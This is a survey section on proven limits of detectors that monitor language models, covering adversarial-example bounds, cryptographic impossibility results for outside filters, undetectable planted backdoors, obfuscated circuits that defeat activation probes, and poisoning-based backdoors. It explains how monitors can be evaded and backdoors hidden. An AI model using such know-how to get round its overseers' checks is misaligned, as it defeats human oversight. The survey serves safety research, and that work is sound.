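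That information could still be the topic. A model that decodes the name of a dangerous chemical may represent it much as it would the same name in plain text, so a probe that responds to the name would work on both encoded and plain text. Cunningham et al. and He et al. mainly compare their probes with other probes and with fine-tuned language models. Those comparisons show which detector works best on the exchanges they tested, but not how close a simple word-based classifier would come to matching it.

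## What has been proved about the limits of fixed detectors

Tests of existing probes can't show that every future probe will fail. A theorem can rule out a whole class of detectors, including ones nobody has built, but only where its assumptions hold. If it shows only that each detector misses some harmful state, a second detector may still catch what the first one missed. A theorem could instead show that there is a model no efficient detector can monitor. Adding detectors wouldn't help with that model, but it may be unlike any that a developer would train.

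The main theorems come from research on image classifiers and on models that someone has tampered with. Whether they apply to probes depends on what the detector has access to, who built the model, which activation states input text can produce, and how real activations are distributed.

### Errors close to almost every state

In a space with many dimensions, a small set can lie close to nearly every other point. Suppose a layer's 4,096 activations at one position can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, with all combinations equally likely, and a probe makes errors only on the 0.1% of states with the highest average activation. The average of so many independent numbers varies little, so the cutoff for these states is only about 0.514, compared with a typical average of 0.5. Raising each activation in a typical state by about 0.014 is therefore enough to cause an error. This moves the state a distance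 of about 0.9, while two random states are typically about 26 apart.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove that no other arrangement of the errors avoids the problem. If a set takes up a share V of such a cube, the share of the cube within a distance ε of it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(V) + √(2π) ε)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For V = 0.001 and ε = 2, this is Φ(−3.09 + 5.01), or about 97%. So if the harmful states that a probe misses fill 0.1% of the cube, nearly every state is within 2 of one of them, whatever the probe's design. Reducing the misses to one in a million helps surprisingly little, since a distance of 3 then reaches more than 99% of the cube.

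The main theorem in the paper concerns a class of inputs, such as pictures of oxen, to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. For a random member of the class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or gives a different label to some point within ε is at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

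This holds for every classifier, including a perfect one. For images, this is alarming because a tiny change to a picture of an ox shouldn't turn it into a traffic light. But a small change to a model's activations may actually turn a harmful answer into a harmless one, and a detector whose output changes accordingly is correct. The calculation with missed states avoids this difficulty because it counts only errors.

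Both calculations depend on the states being widely spread. If harmful states fill only the middle half of each activation's range, their density is 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ times that of a uniform distribution over the full range. The theorem then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 21, but two such states are typically only 13 apart. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that the natural members of a class may sit far inside the region that the classifier assigns to it.

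Real activations are unlikely to fill a cube evenly, and the number of dimensions is a poor guide to how concentrated they are. Shafahi and colleagues show this by enlarging images of handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions, but the best possible classifier becomes no easier to fool after adjusting for the larger image size. In their experiments, classifiers of small colour photographs were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits, although both kinds of image had about 3,000 dimensions. The 4,096 activations that a probe reads may therefore have far fewer effective dimensions.

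### When a smooth process generates the data

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, allow the data to be concentrated, but assume that a smooth process generates them. The process draws d independent numbers from a normal distribution and passes them through a function G, which turns them into an image. A change of size t in the numbers can change the image by at most Lt. If a classifier divides the images into two equally common classes, then at least

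1 − √(π/2) exp(−(η/L)² / 2)

of the images have another image within a distance η that gets a different label and that G could also have generated. With η = 2L, this is 83%. If d is 4,096 and L is 1, and the images are about as long as the vectors of numbers behind them, their typical length is about 64. A change of 2 is then about 3% of that length.

A detector usually flags much less than half of its inputs. If it flags one input in 1,000, the more general version of the theorem implies that at least 99.98% of the flagged inputs are within 2L of an unflagged one. Only about 14% of the unflagged inputs must be that close to a flagged one. Moving a typical flagged input out of the flagged region therefore takes a smaller change than moving a typical unflagged input into it.

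Fawzi and colleagues show that a classifier comes closest to the limit on robustness when its boundary is flat in the space of the original d numbers. If activations followed this normal distribution, a linear probe would be as robust as any detector that flagged the same share of states. More complicated probes could be more accurate, but the same limit would apply to them.

However, the theorem assumes that a smooth function of normally distributed numbers describes the activations, and nobody has shown that it does. A prompt consists of discrete tokens, and changing one word can move the activations a long way. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, no smooth process with many dimensions can describe natural images. Similarly, a robust detector for harmful text would show that the activations don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

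### Detecting altered inputs and classifying them

As well as labelling states harmful or harmless, a probe could reject states that look unusual. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much easier this is than labelling every altered state correctly, assuming unlimited computation.

Suppose a detector labels an unaltered input correctly and, for every input within distance ε of it, either gives the same label or rejects. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects and is correct for every input within ε/2 of the unaltered one. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of that input for one the detector accepts, and uses the accepted input's label.

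For example, let the unaltered input be at 0 on a line, and let ε be 2. Someone moves the input to 1, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 2 and finds at least one accepted input, because the detector accepts 0. Any accepted input it finds has the correct label, because every point in that range is within ε of the original.

The search is easy on a line, but not in a space of activations. Trying only two values for each of 4,096 activations would mean checking more than 10¹²³³ states, so Tramèr's classifier is fully specified but normally impossible to run in practice. It needs no more training data than the detector, however, so the theorem is a useful check on ambitious claims. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors of altered images, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. The 75% accuracy claimed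 for one detector, for changes of up to 2.9, implied a slow classifier with 75% accuracy for changes of up to 1.45. The best classifier available reached 30%. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust within ε/2, a detector can be made robust within ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. However, it may also reject some unaltered inputs that the classifier labelled correctly. So letting a defence reject inputs can at most double the distance within which it is robust, unless limits on computation make one task easier than the other.

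Tramèr's proof works for any measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, such as the number of word changes needed to turn one prompt into another. It also requires the correct label to stay the same within the chosen distance, which is harder to satisfy. One changed word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, and an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. The theorem therefore has little bearing on detecting harmful requests in general, but it gives some reason to doubt that a check for unusual activations would make a weak probe robust.

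### What a certificate guarantees

Some detectors can be certified on individual inputs, meaning there is a proof that no change up to a stated size can cause an undetected error. According to Tramèr, a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) has a certified accuracy of 37% on a standard set of small photographs when every pixel can change by up to 8/255 of its range. A certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) reaches 39% for changes half as large, so the results nearly match the theorem's factor of two. Doubling both limits gives 32% for the detector and 33% for the classifier.

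These are positive results, and the detector is efficient enough to run. They also show that a proof of robustness can leave most inputs without a guarantee.

For a linear probe, a certificate in activation space takes one division. The distance from a state x to the probe's boundary is

|w · x + b − τ| / ‖w‖

If a flagged state scores 3 above the threshold and the probe's weight vector w has length 1, no change to the state smaller than 3 can stop the probe from flagging it. But this certificate covers only states near one that the probe already flags, so it doesn't protect against a harmful answer that starts from a distant state. It also doesn't limit what a user can do by rewording the request, unless someone proves how far each rewording can move the activations. A certificate for the fixed-detector claim would have to cover every harmful output that a user can obtain.

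### Filters that can't see inside the model

Cryptography offers a different kind of limit. Harmful and harmless cases may differ in a way that no efficient algorithm can find. Cryptographers usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that sit outside a language model. Its main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts that runs about as fast as the innocent one. The model answers the adversarial prompts harmfully, and no filter much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent prompts. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a known amount of computation to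 solve. The table shows what this theorem and three others in the paper require.

| What the filter reads | Filters that fail | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Any much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompt | Any efficient filter | One-way functions exist, and the model shares a secret key with malicious users |
| Prompt | Any efficient filter | Public-key encryption exists, and malicious users have the model's public key |
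| Prompt and answer | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and a measure that nobody can consult directly defines harm |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist but haven't proved it.

The first theorem doesn't apply to a probe in the same way. An outside filter fails because it lacks the computing power to recognise the danger. The model does that computation anyway, and a probe can read the results with little extra computation. Ball and colleagues conclude only that filters outside the model's architecture and weights can't make it safe. Their theorem is a reason to look inside the model, although it doesn't guarantee that a simple probe could read what is there.

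The result about answers applies to outputs whose harm no efficient algorithm can recognise. A perfect detector would still exist in the sense of the existence claim, but its judge would take too long to run. Ball and colleagues point out that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. An expert can recognise the harm in many of the answers that worry developers, such as working instructions for a weapon. The theorem is more relevant to outputs such as a long business plan whose consequences are hard to foresee.

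Each of the four theorems is about a model constructed in its proof. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that these models behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into practical ones. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary language model already has the weakness.

### Inspecting a model before anyone uses it

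An untrusted party that trains a model could plant a backdoor, a change that makes the model behave differently on inputs with a hidden trigger. Access to the weights may not be enough to detect it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two results about classifiers with backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

If one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer using any training procedure can add a backdoor to a classifier that no efficient test can find by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. Even someone who can read the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier's output differs from the original's, unless they have the trainer's secret key.

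In the second result, the defender has the complete weights and training data but can't efficiently tell whether the classifier has a backdoor. This is a stronger guarantee, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for certain small networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The proof also relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The result doesn't cover transformers, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them.

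The defender in both results has to judge the model without seeing a triggering input. An activation probe has an easier task because it runs while the model is processing the suspicious input. In the first result, Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the mechanism from someone who reads the weights. A monitor might therefore detect the mechanism as it runs, even if nobody could have found a triggering input in advance. Most people who write jailbreaks also have no secret key and didn't train the model.

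The same paper gives a defence that needs no detection. The defence adds random noise to the input several times and averages the classifier's outputs, so that small changes to the input can't have a large effect. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger can change the input. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the classifier less accurate. Because the defence assumes that changes to numerical inputs are small, it doesn't apply directly to a prompt that someone has completely rewritten.

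### Watching the model as it runs

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the setting closest to that of an activation probe. The detector has the complete description of a function and the input the function is processing, so it can compute every intermediate value.

"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" defines detection through a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f with outputs 0 or 1. The trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with f*, a function from the same family that gives a different output at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger is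 random because, if the attacker could choose it, detection could be impossible even for very simple functions.

When computation is unlimited, the defender's chance of winning depends on the family's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a function for every possible assignment of 0s and 1s to those inputs. The defender's best strategy wins with a probability of 1 minus roughly a constant times dε, though never less than one half. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender is almost certain to win. If it affects one in 100, the defender may do no better than guessing.

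The defender can win by learning to predict what a more ordinary function would do. The defender collects the suspicious function's outputs on random inputs, fits a new function to them, and uses it to predict the output for the input in question. If ε is one in a million, a sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including an altered one. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspicious function's actual output.

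This takes exponential time in general. If an efficient algorithm can learn the family from examples, there is also an efficient defence. But for the family of all circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing. They assume that one-way functions exist and that an efficient program can obfuscate circuits, rewriting them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two circuits with the same behaviour. In their proof, the backdoor changes only one input out of 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

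This theorem covers probes in principle. Any efficient probe on the circuit's intermediate values is an efficient defence, so it must fail on the circuits in the proof, and access to the internals therefore doesn't guarantee detection. However, the theorem shows only that such circuits exist. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation, but find it much more plausible that training could obscure a mechanism in a less formal way. A developer also has the training data and a record of the training process, which could help. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the same limit holds for circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. Such circuits may be more like one pass through a transformer, because a transformer's number of layers doesn't grow with the prompt.

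Another important difference is that the game's output is a single bit. An output of 1 is not suspicious or harmful in itself, and is wrong only because f would have given 0. When a language model writes dangerous instructions, a defender can often recognise the danger from the text without knowing what another model would have written. The theorem therefore applies much better to harmful actions that look exactly like legitimate ones than to openly harmful answers.

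### A defence that reads the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues also prove a positive result for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. The defence counts the tests the tree runs on an input and flags the input if there are too many.

Suppose every tree has at most 1,000 possible end points, each input is a random string of bits, and a tree reads one bit at a time. The chance that a tree reads at least 30 bits of an input is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. Suppose the original tree reads *a* bits of the trigger and the altered tree reads *b*. Their outputs differ on the trigger, so they also differ on every input that matches the trigger on those bits. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total. If the trees can differ on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, then a + b must be at least 60. The original tree almost always reads fewer than 30 bits,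 so the altered one must read more than 30. A rule that flags any input on which the tree reads at least 30 bits therefore catches nearly every trigger and almost never raises a false alarm.

For decision trees, there is a fixed detector that examines how a tree reaches its answer, takes no longer than one run of the tree, and needs no examples of triggers. It relies on the structure of decision trees and assumes that the inputs are uniformly random. No comparable result is known for transformers.

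It may also be hard to find the right quantity to monitor. Christiano and colleagues describe a small logical formula with a backdoor. On random inputs, every combination of values at each step of the formula occurs at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checked each step separately for unusual values would miss the backdoor when it fired. But an equivalent formula contains a part that becomes true for only a tiny share of inputs, including the trigger. Whether a simple monitor works can therefore depend on how the computation is written, even when the function is the same.

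### Backdoors that a model learns from examples

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that the cryptographic results don't apply to one common kind of backdoor. In this kind, an attacker adds misleading examples to the training data, and the model gets information about the trigger only from the examples' labels. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule for triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can learn the rule by running the same procedure.

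Suppose training reliably produces a model whose backdoor responds to 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs. The defender's copy, used as a detector, would then miss about 5% of triggers and falsely flag about 2% of other inputs. A rule that no efficient algorithm can learn would defeat the defender, but the attacker couldn't teach it to the model in this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The success of the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the attacker's rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule belonged to a class believed to be hard to learn.

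The argument is a reply to pessimism about ordinary training but offers only limited support for the fixed-detector claim. The defender needs labelled examples of the attacker's triggers, which may be rare and unknown until after an attack. The guarantee also assumes that the defender can train a network as powerful as the attacker's. Kaneko describes a linear probe on fixed internal vectors as suboptimal for this purpose, so the probes that take the least compute to run may miss even a rule that the model has learned from examples.
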